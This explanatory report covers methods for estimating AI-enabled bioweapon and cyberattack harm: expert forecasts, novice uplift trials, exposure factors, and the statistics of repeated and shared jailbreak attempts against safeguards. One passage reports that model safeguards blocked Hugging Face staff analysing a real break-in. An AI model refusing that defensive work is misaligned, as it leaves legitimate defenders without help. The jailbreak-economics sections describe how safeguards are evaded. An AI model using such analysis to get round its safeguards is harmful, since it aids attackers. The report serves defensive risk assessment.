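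For two of the nine pathways, the simulated answers implied that the AI of late 2025 reduced expected harm. One reason was that the simulated experts thought unreliable AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers. The other was that, as described above, they often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average. An estimator who saw only the final figure could easily mistake the apparent reduction for evidence that the AI was safe.

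### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The largest survey on biological risk covered the final outcome but few of the steps leading to it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) summarises the answers of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various AI capabilities would change that chance. The table gives the median expert's answers.

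| Condition | Chance of such an epidemic in the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Together, the safeguards in the last row remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The safeguards are that developers keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, and that the major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Because the 0.4% figure reflects all of these measures, a developer can't use it to show what its own refusals and filters achieve. The figure also wouldn't apply if attackers could download an equally capable model.

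Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey results would then imply a risk of 1.5% a year.

Later forecasts don't support that reading. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after o3's result. Their median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%. The two surveys involved different groups, and the later one also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, so their results aren't strictly comparable. Still, forecasters as a whole had evidently not moved to 1.5% after AI passed the test.

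Asking experts what they would believe if a model reached some score has two problems. When a model passes a test years early, an expert may conclude that the danger has arrived early or that the test was a poorer sign of danger than it seemed, and an answer given in advance does not show which conclusion they will draw. The answer may also reflect other things the expert would expect in a world where AI had advanced so quickly, not just the effect of the capability in question.

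Forecasts varied widely around the median. In the later survey, the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The forecasters then learned the results of the 153-person laboratory trial mentioned earlier, which found no significant effect of AI. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2% and the range narrowed considerably. The forecasters had also seen each other's answers by then, so the trial may not be the only reason their forecasts converged.

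Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what they would predict if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median forecast rose to 0.7%, so the forecasters thought that making novices five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory would only about double the chance of an outbreak.

### Whether to ask about the total directly

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about the total risk, while SaferAI asks them about the parts of an attack and multiplies the answers. SaferAI's method does not obviously give better estimates. An expert who has worked with a model for weeks knows far more about it than its benchmark scores, and can use that knowledge to answer a direct question about yearly damage. They can also allow for reactions that a fixed multiplication leaves out. Gangs will attack more often if attacks become more profitable,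 and as losses mount, firms will spend more on defence and the easiest victims will run out. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although more people would probably try if success became more likely.

SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts asked a broad question each imagine a different scenario. Developers and defenders also couldn't tell from a single total which step of the attack to work on. The researchers cite older studies in which breaking a question into parts improved the answers, though they are not sure the findings apply to their models. They agree that holding behaviour fixed is a serious weakness, but doubt that experts can work through all the reactions in their heads.

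They are right that a total alone is hard to examine. They also argue that experts agree more readily on narrow questions, but that is a poor reason to prefer such questions. If experts agree about every step and still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together. Multiplying their answers in a structure that the modeller chose hides that disagreement without resolving it.

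The closest thing to a comparison is in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025). Righetti built a six-part model of individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic, and asked six subject experts and five superforecasters to estimate each part. Each participant then saw the product of their own answers and gave an "all things considered" estimate, which could differ from it. Several people changed their totals, but overall the products were close to the final estimates. This supports the method less than it seems to, because the participants had read Righetti's reasoning and seen the product before giving their own total.

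Direct answers have their own problems. Righetti asked experts what would happen if AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median estimate of expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. Medians from separate questions don't have to be exactly consistent, but someone who saw only the death estimates would think AI made far less difference than someone who saw only the probabilities.

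Breaking the problem into parts showed where the uncertainty came from. In the scenario without new AI help, the range spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of people able to make a virus, about 100 for the chance of an epidemic, and about 1,000 for expected deaths. More research on who has the skills would therefore leave most of the uncertainty in place.

An estimator can use both approaches. Experts can estimate the total before they see any calculation, then estimate the parts, and then explain any gap between their first total and the one the parts imply. A large gap may reveal a reaction or a route that the model leaves out. SaferAI's researchers say they would like to check their narrow questions against broad ones in this way, but have lacked the time and money.

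### Few answers that anyone can score

Comparing two sets of judgements cannot show that either is accurate, and there are few outcomes to check them against. As noted earlier, thirty years without a biological attack are compatible with any yearly chance up to about 10%, so that record barely helps to distinguish a forecast of 0.3% from one of 1.5%.

Ransomware is common enough to provide more data, but AI models and criminals' habits change at the same time, so it is hard to trace a change in attacks to one level of capability. Murray and colleagues suggest looking for effects large enough to be obvious. One of their models predicts a substantial rise in double-extortion attacks per gang once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and security companies should be able to detect that rise.

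AI forecasters could at least make it cheaper to repeat the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses a group of AI models to forecast biological, cyber and other catastrophic risks every week, including how those risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. According to the institute, the best models now approach superforecasters' accuracy on its ForecastBench test. But accuracy on questions that resolve reasonably soon is only indirect evidence of accuracy about rare disasters.

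Experts can also predict something that researchers will soon measure. Before the laboratory trial reported its results, Parry and colleagues had their 77 forecasters predict what share of novices would complete three core tasks. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it; the actual figures were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%, although the groups were too small for a firm ranking. This is some reason to include skilled forecasters on a panel, and not to assume that laboratory experts are the best judges of what a novice can do there.

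These results don't provide a simple way to correct for expert bias. Participants in the earlier survey expected AI to take longer to match virologists on a test than it did, while the later group overestimated how much AI would help novices with lab work. The 15 forecasters who predicted the trial most accurately also didn't have a very different view of the larger risk. They had initially put the chance of a major outbreak at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group, and their individual answers still ranged widely.

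## Measure the effect of AI help in trials with people

Researchers can measure some of what the experts had to guess. In an *uplift trial*, a type of randomised controlled trial (RCT), they randomly assign people to work with or without an AI model and compare how well the groups do. Random assignment matters because people who chose to use AI might also be more skilled or determined. Both groups can normally use the internet, so the difference in their results shows what the model adds to ordinary search.

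### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the 153-person trial whose result surprised forecasters. The trial was the largest of its kind when it came out. The research group Active Site recruited novices around Boston, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. In the summer of 2025 they came to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. All of them could use the internet, but 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, while the other 76 had AI tools blocked.

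Participants had a list of goals, an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials that included some they didn't need, but no instructions for doing the work. Three of the five tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) model the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues registered in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed all three. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

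| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main measure) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | – |
| A "typical" task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. The models may have helped with growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and that group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The 1.42 in the last row comes from a statistical model that pools the evidence from all the tasks. Hong and colleagues added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they chose in advance. (The two upper limits of 2.62 match by coincidence.)

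Multiplying the chance of success at every laboratory step in an attack pathway by 1.42 would probably overstate the effect of AI help. Over three steps, this gives a 2.9-fold increase, but the estimate from the same statistical model for the three core tasks together is only 1.32-fold, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. A likely reason is that the same capable people tend to succeed at every task, so gains on separate tasks don't compound as they would if success at each were independent.

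### What the null result rules out

The data are too imprecise to show that AI made no difference. Given the interval on the main measure, AI could have cut a novice's chance of finishing by three-quarters, multiplied it by 2.6, or had any effect in between. If a hypothetical pathway had a baseline of 1,000 expected deaths a year and AI affected only this part of it, the trial would be compatible with anything from 240 to 2,620 expected deaths a year.

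The result is more informative in percentage points. For the same counts, Newcombe's method, a standard way to compare two proportions, gives an interval from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 7. This rules out the 15-point rise, from 12% to 27%, that the forecasters had expected. But their forecast implies a ratio of 2.25, which is still inside the interval for the ratio. A harm model that multiplies probabilities uses the ratio, which the trial hardly constrains.

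Hong and colleagues expected the tasks to be easier. They assumed that 18.8% of participants would finish without AI and 40.4% with it, and at those rates 150 people would have been enough. At the success rate they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a new trial would need roughly 320 people in each group. Giving participants more time might also help, since more of them would finish.

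### Trials of written work

Written tasks are easier to organise, and recent trials that use them mostly find a clear effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology questions and coding tasks. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. To test Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons expertise to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. All three compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet.

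| Task | People | Time | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight sets of biology questions and coding tasks | 57 novices | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | Odds of success 4.16 times as high (95% interval 2.63–6.87) |
| Weapon-acquisition plan | Groups of 8–10 | Up to 2 days | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Scores 2.53 times as high with Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Sonnet 4 |
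| Virus-recovery protocol | 12 with Mythos Preview, 10 with Opus 4.6, 6 with internet only | 16 hours | Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 | On average 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6 |

The group sizes in the second row come from the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which in July 2025 listed Anthropic as the only one of seven developers with such a trial. The ratios come from a comparison of studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

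These results are different quantities, though people call them all "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label for studies because the word specifies neither the design nor the quantity measured. The 4.16 is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times, so multiplying a probability by 4.16 would overstate the effect. The 2.53 is a ratio of marks on a grading sheet, not of probabilities.

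The virus protocols are even harder to convert into a chance of success. Graders checked each one for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure, so a protocol with four is as useless as one with seven. Even the best protocol had two. If failures were independent and equally likely at each of the 18 points, which is unrealistic, an average of 6.6 failures would mean a 0.03% chance of a protocol with none, and an average of 4.3 would mean a 0.7% chance. Cutting the average by a third would therefore raise the chance of a flawless protocol 27-fold but leave it below 1%. These percentages illustrate how little an average mark reveals about the chance of success, and should not be used as estimates of it.

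The designs also vary in quality. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned the 47 people who did the coding tasks, while the other ten alternated between working with and without AI. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet-only group, but gives no confidence interval and doesn't say whether it assigned people at random. With only six people in the comparison group, one unusually good or bad participant could change the result substantially.

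Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares novices planning with its Beam model to novices planning with an existing model, Kimi K3. That is a sensible comparison for deciding whether a release adds to what people can already get. But the report concludes, from a small group with a significant outlier, that neither model gives novices material uplift. Comparing two models can't show how much either one helps beyond what the internet alone provides, and a small, noisy sample can't establish that an effect is absent.

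### Why written and physical results differ

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two large novice studies and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. Part of the reason is that participants can hand in the model's answer on a written task. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices using them, scoring 49% against 25% on one molecular biology test. In a laboratory, participants have to carry out the advice themselves, and an error that would lose a few marks on a written test can ruin weeks of work.

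There are two explanations for why the laboratory novices didn't gain more. One is that the work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by watching and doing. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation, but more than half the internet-only group grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it depends on tacit skill. The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. They often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and completing that task was the one step of 22 at which the AI group fell behind.

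*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a later reanalysis of the participants' conversations, at least partly supports the second explanation. It reports that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. A mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA pieces and assembly method, while a 2026 model recommended the right ones. If bad advice was the main barrier, the null result may already be out of date, but better models may change little if the main barrier is tacit skill. Only another trial can settle this, because correct advice in a transcript doesn't show that a novice could have followed it.

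### Trials in hacking

A hacking trial could avoid this gap between plan and execution, since volunteers can attempt a complete attack on a test network without hurting anyone. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed only one IT professional, who was new to hacking contests and used an AI tool. It compared that person's results with those of contestants in a national competition who had no such tool. The newcomer gained knowledge and confidence, but a study with one participant can't separate the tool's effect from the person's own skill.

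Tests on cyber ranges measure what a model does alone. They are the right evidence about an attacker who types a goal and leaves the model to work, but weaker evidence about an amateur who directs each step, because people can get less out of a model than it achieves by itself, as the biology novices did. Someone estimating the harm from such amateurs would want a trial in which one group of novices attacks a range with the model and another attacks it with ordinary hacking tools.

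### From volunteers to attackers

Participants in Active Site's laboratory trial didn't have to buy equipment, obtain materials or hide what they were doing, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. Novices without these advantages would probably succeed less often than the 5% to 7% in the trial, with or without AI.

Real attackers might also try much harder than the volunteers, who earned an hourly wage and a completion bonus, could not study outside the sessions, and had at most 156 hours. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. With a year to work, the AI group might have turned its lead at the intermediate steps into finished tasks. But the internet-only group would have improved too, and if both groups eventually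 succeeded, AI would have saved time without making anything newly possible. It is also unclear whether more effort with the models would have helped. Heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, although 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine and may have missed useful help.

The volunteers worked alone with general-purpose models, whereas attackers could choose specialised biology tools or team up with an AI expert. Anthropic tested that kind of team on a defensive problem, giving five pairs of a biologist and an AI expert 16 hours with Mythos 5.1 to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the teams with plant-disease specialists from the others, and the best team without a specialist beat a specialist team on every measure. No team worked without the model, so uplift can't be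 measured from this exercise.

Seven of the nine participants who were asked said the task would have been impossible without AI help. Such opinions are a poor substitute for a comparison group. Over the eight weeks of the Active Site trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did.

The models in the trial were also from mid-2025. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the company's capability assessments show Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift. That doesn't contradict the trial, because Fable 5 is a later model and the statement doesn't rest on a comparable laboratory result. Results of written trials changed in a similar way between model generations. The comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* includes two trials from 2024, one of them with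 Claude 3, that found no significant effect. Trials in 2025 found larger effects. The 2024 trials were small and could have missed a real effect, but better models are the more obvious explanation for the change.

### One kind of attacker, one generation of models

Despite these limits, only a trial measures uplift directly, because it tests what people manage to do, rather than the model alone (as a benchmark does) or what experts believe (as an elicitation does). METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), an essay by a co-author of the Active Site study, adds that the trial measured what novices can do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a leading biology benchmark.

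Time is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial took four people more than a year, and developers released four frontier models while it was running. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR therefore proposes testing several models together, perhaps twice a year, and using the results to check the benchmarks that companies run in between. This works if a developer can tighten safeguards after a bad result, but not for downloadable weights, because nobody can withdraw them after release.

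Other critics think researchers are testing the wrong people. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a reply to the Active Site result, argues that uplift to experts matters more and will come first. A state weapons programme already has laboratories and trained staff, so a trial with novices shows very little about how much AI would help it. METR considers expert trials feasible but much more difficult, because expert teams are hard to recruit and success at novel research is hard to define. Anthropic's trials with biologists partly address this criticism, but they stop at a written plan, and the company sometimes skips them for models that don't advance the frontier. MCNAIR has urged Anthropic to run larger human tests.

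Even a perfect trial can't measure how many people would attempt an attack, which is one factor in the harm formula, because the researchers decide how many people take part. Suppose ten people a year attempt some attack and 1% succeed, which makes 0.1 successes a year. If a trial shows that AI doubles the success rate, the estimate rises to 0.2. But if AI also leads 40 more people a year to try, the true figure is 50 × 0.02, or one success a year, which is ten times the baseline rather than double.

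## Estimate how much access attackers gain despite safeguards

The volunteers in the Active Site trial used models with the safety filters off, and SaferAI's experts estimated what criminals could do with full use of a model. Real attackers usually have to get past refusals, filters, monitoring or identity checks. The harm model therefore also needs an estimate, for each attack pathway, of how much of the AI's help attackers can get under a given release condition.

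### The exposure factor

Anterola and colleagues use an *exposure factor*, which is the added harm under one release condition divided by the added harm under public access. Public access has a factor of 1. If a model would add $140 million of harm a year under public access and $14 million if only vetted customers had access, vetted access has a factor of 0.1.

The factor varies because attackers can get access in different ways under each release condition. When a company keeps a model for internal use, an attacker has to be an employee, break into the company or steal the weights. Under vetted access, attackers can also use front companies, stolen customer accounts and resellers. Under public access, anyone can open an account, but the developer can still monitor use and block users. The developer loses that control once the weights are downloadable, because users can copy the model, retrain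 it, remove its safeguards and build it into automated attack tools.

The table gives some of Anterola and colleagues' values for hacking. They sort attackers into five tiers, adapted from RAND's scale.

| Release condition | Low-skilled attackers (tier 1) | Ransomware gangs that target large firms (tier 3) | States (tier 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Public access | 1 | 1 | 1 |
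| Public access with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| Internal use | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

Anterola and colleagues chose these values without measurements and call them targets for an audit. They set the factor for vetted access 90 times higher for states than for low-skilled attackers, who, unlike states, usually can't pose as legitimate customers.

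In the row for filtered access, by contrast, less skilled attackers keep more access. This could be right if the filters mostly cover advanced work, even though skilled attackers should be better at getting round them. Anthropic's cyber classifiers for Fable 5 aim to block ransomware, malware and exploit writing, but fraud and scams that involve no malware are outside their scope. Unless another filter blocks the request, an amateur who sends fake invoices may lose less help than a state that wants a new exploit.

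Anterola and colleagues break the factor into five parts:

**exposure factor = access × capability kept × throughput × detection failure + leakage**

*Access* is how many attackers can get an account. *Capability kept* is how much useful help remains after refusals and filters, and *throughput* is how much work attackers can do within usage limits. *Detection failure* is how often monitoring fails to stop attackers. *Leakage* is help that attackers get outside these controls, for example from stolen model weights.

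Suppose a fifth of gangs get vetted accounts. Those gangs keep 80% of the model's useful help, can do half as much work as they would under public access, and escape detection half the time. Multiplying these gives 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.04. If leakage adds 0.02, the factor is 0.06. Perfect identity checks would remove the 0.04 but leave the 0.02 from leakage.

As with the steps of an attack, multiplying averages can mislead. A gang deceptive enough to pass an identity check is probably also better than average at avoiding detection. Anterola and colleagues' values seem to neglect this. They assume that about 1% of low-skilled attackers and nearly all states would get vetted accounts. Leaving leakage aside, their values then imply that the remaining controls cut the help either group gets by about 90%. If a state could keep half of that help, its factor would be 0.5 rather than 0.09.

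An exposure factor near zero for internal use also covers only human attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's investigation attributed mainly to an internal-only research model. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but safeguards blocked requests that contained the attacker's real commands and code. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, a downloadable model, on their own machines. The exposure factor measures only the reduction in attackers' access, so an estimator has to account separately for how safeguards hinder defenders.

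### Adding access to a model that assumes it

Murray and colleagues left safeguards out of SaferAI's models of hacking risk because attackers could jailbreak even frontier AI models in 2025, which suggested that determined attackers could access most capabilities. They propose adding the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access, and expect this term to matter more as safeguards improve.

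The term should multiply only the harm that AI adds, because attackers who fail to get access can carry on without AI:

**expected harm = baseline + access × (harm with full AI help − baseline)**

In the invented extortion example, baseline harm was $100 million a year, and full AI help raised harm to $240 million. If 30% of gangs get access, expected harm is $100 million + 0.3 × $140 million, or $142 million. Multiplying $240 million by 0.3 would give $72 million, which is less than the harm the gangs do without AI.

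This calculation treats the gangs that get access as typical. If they are the most capable 30% and would account for 60% of the added harm, the total is $184 million.

The access term is also on a different scale from the exposure factor. SaferAI starts from unrestricted use, which is closer to downloadable weights than to public access. Using Anterola and colleagues' values, filtered public access gives ransomware gangs 0.55 of the exposure of ordinary public access but only about 0.28 of the exposure of downloadable weights (0.55 ÷ 2). Multiplying a SaferAI estimate by 0.55 instead of 0.28 would therefore double the estimated added harm.

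### A hundred attempts

Safeguard tests often report how frequently a single attempt succeeds. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a company that tests AI models, gives this rate for jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. An attacker can try more than once, and if each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

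**P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

The table applies the formula to Gray Swan's results for two models released in November 2026.

| Model and subject | One attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9% | 25% | 95% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical | 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, biological | 6.2% | 47% | 99.8% |

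An attack success rate of 1.4% per attempt is strong protection against someone who tries once, but someone who tries 100 times has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. Halving the rate to 0.7% would lower that chance only to about 50%.

But an attacker may need more than one success. Suppose an attack needs ten answers, and the attacker has a 76% chance of getting each one within 100 attempts. If every answer needs its own jailbreak, the chance of getting all ten is 0.76¹⁰, or about 6%. If one technique works for every question, the chance stays at 76%. Developers therefore worry most about *universal* jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests.

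### Why attempts are not independent

Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026 suggests that the formula's assumption of independence is badly wrong. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages broke a safeguard. If each message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, anyone who sent 25 messages would have had an even chance of breaking a safeguard. The average participant sent about 1,260, yet only 26% of participants succeeded. Those who did averaged 133 breaks each. Many participants may have given up after a few messages, but a skilled minority also seems likely to have found techniques that worked and reused them.

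The formula can be too pessimistic when attackers differ in skill. Suppose a tenth of attackers succeed on 14% of attempts and the rest never succeed. The average success rate is still 1.4%, but after 100 attempts each, only about 10% of attackers have got through, instead of the 76% the formula gives.

Sharing techniques has the opposite effect. If 50 attackers each make ten attempts, with a 1.4% chance of success per attempt, each has a 13% chance of getting access when working alone. If they share what they find, one success gives all of them access, and the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 99.9%. An estimator therefore has to consider whether the attackers in a pathway trade techniques. Ransomware gangs already buy and sell tools, while someone secretly planning a biological attack may have nobody safe to ask.

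Bans can stop an attacker early. If each failed attempt carries a 10% chance that the developer closes the account, an attacker who succeeds on 1.4% of attempts has about a 12% chance of succeeding before the ban. With five accounts the chance rises to nearly half, and with ten it reaches 73%. The effectiveness of bans therefore depends on how hard it is to open or steal another account.

Fixes can also cut an attack short, but only if they come quickly and cover most of the techniques that work. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* criticizes developers for setting their own timelines for fixing reported jailbreaks and not guaranteeing that they will act. It also cites research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. Fixing one jailbreak out of a hundred would hardly slow an attacker who can find the others.

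### Passing a test with no failures

A developer may report that a safeguard test found no failures at all. How much this proves depends on the number of trials. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* random, independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of about:

**p = 3/n**

If a model passes every one of n independent trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule to safety tests. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100 takes 299 trials without a failure, one in 1,000 takes about 3,000, and one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A perfect score on AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful prompts, rules out only failure rates above one in 174. A model that fails on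 one in 1,000 prompts would still get a perfect score 59% of the time.

The number of prompts also tends to overstate the evidence, because test writers often produce many variants from one template. If each template has 25 variants whose results are modestly correlated (0.1), 30,000 prompts provide about as much evidence as 8,800 independent ones. They would then rule out rates above about one in 2,900, instead of one in 10,000.

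The limit applies only to requests that resemble the test prompts, however many prompts the test contains. An attacker doesn't draw requests at random. Suppose a filter fails on one phrasing in a million. A random test of 30,000 prompts would almost certainly miss such phrasings, but an attacker who finds one can use it every time. Kaur shows that a clean test result sets no limit on the failure rate in real use unless we make some assumption linking the test to real use.

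Testers can search for failures as an attacker would, adjusting each message based on the last reply. But an expert who sends 100 messages this way has run one trial, not 100. A second trial requires a different tester to start over without knowing what the first one learned.

A single failed search can be good evidence that safeguards are strong if the search would have exposed weak ones. In Kaur's illustrative example, a search breaks weak safeguards 90% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time. If the search fails, the odds that the safeguards are weak fall ninefold, since weak safeguards would survive 10% of the time and strong ones 90%. A fixed test of rare failures might need thousands of prompts to provide equally strong evidence. But if the same search also broke strong safeguards 85% of the time, its failure would cut the odds by only a third. Testers can estimate how often a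 search breaks weak safeguards by trying it on a model whose safeguards are known to be weak. Kaur finds that developers often build such comparison models but almost never publish the result.

### Current measurements

The research organisation FAR.AI measures safeguards by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. This cost is easier to use in a harm model than a failure rate, because an estimator can compare it with the attacker's budget. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that testing in July found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A gang hoping for a $100,000 ransom could easily afford $300, so the access term for such gangs should probably be close to 1 for the two weaker models.

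The full study, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a minimum cost for breaking the models that withstood its attacks, but does not conclude that they are secure. FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 guided by experts. By the rule of three, 1,000 random failures mean that at most about one combination in 333 works, so a random search would take at least 333 tries on average. A skilled attacker might need far fewer. AI Frontiers reports that a jailbreak got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had withstood the study's attacks.

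Averages across many models are less useful for estimating access. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, found that attacks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%, an increase of 7.57 percentage points. The previous version found an increase of 19.8 points, but the consortium warns against reading the smaller figure as an improvement because it changed the models, prompts, attacks and graders between versions.

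Three models in the MLCommons test, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. Attackers would use the plain requests instead, so the lower rates under attack don't mean that they would get less help than the baseline shows. The scores matter less for downloadable models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because users can remove the safeguards.

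Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces another measure, which combines an adversarial test with four public ones and gives credit for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones. The combined score is useful for choosing a product, but estimating attackers' access requires the adversarial result on its own. A model could improve its combined score by refusing fewer harmless requests while remaining just as easy to jailbreak.

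### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

A failure rate counts a jailbreak that yields a mildly improper answer the same as one that yields a working attack. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a severity scale to separate them. The scale resembles CVSS, the standard system for rating software flaws, and rates jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how broad their scope is and how easy they are to deploy.

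Anthropic had published its own, more detailed draft in mid-2026, after the dispute over a jailbreak of Fable 5. It argued that developers and governments lacked a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. The draft's scale has five levels, from informational to critical, each several times more serious than the one below. The criteria are much like the Forum's, but also include how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A technique that is already public scores highest on that criterion, and one that takes months of specialist work to find scores lowest.

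Anthropic rates a jailbreak by how much capability it adds to the tools attackers already have. In its example, someone jailbreaks a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious before anyone knew of the flaw, but every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would get the lowest rating today. Ratings can therefore fall because attackers' other tools have improved, even if total harm has not fallen.

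Severity ratings can help an estimator judge how much capability attackers keep and how fast a technique might spread. They can't supply the numbers, because "several times more serious" doesn't specify a multiplier, and a rating of known jailbreaks doesn't show how many remain to be found. The ratings also include uplift, which the harm model already counts in the chance of success, so multiplying expected harm by a severity score would count uplift twice.

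### Evidence for an audit

A developer that claims a low exposure factor should be able to support each part of it. The table lists the evidence that Anterola and colleagues call for, with some additions.

| Part of the factor | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|
| Access | The share of false applications that identity checks accept, including those with forged documents or faked faces; the number of stolen accounts; checks for front companies and resellers |
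| Capability kept | Results of repeated, independent searches for jailbreaks, with the severity of each one found |
| Throughput | Usage limits per customer, and the number of accounts one attacker could control |
| Detection failure | The share of planted misuse that monitoring misses; the share of traffic it covers; the time from detection to a ban |
| Leakage | Tests of the security around the weights; controls on employees who could copy or misuse the model |

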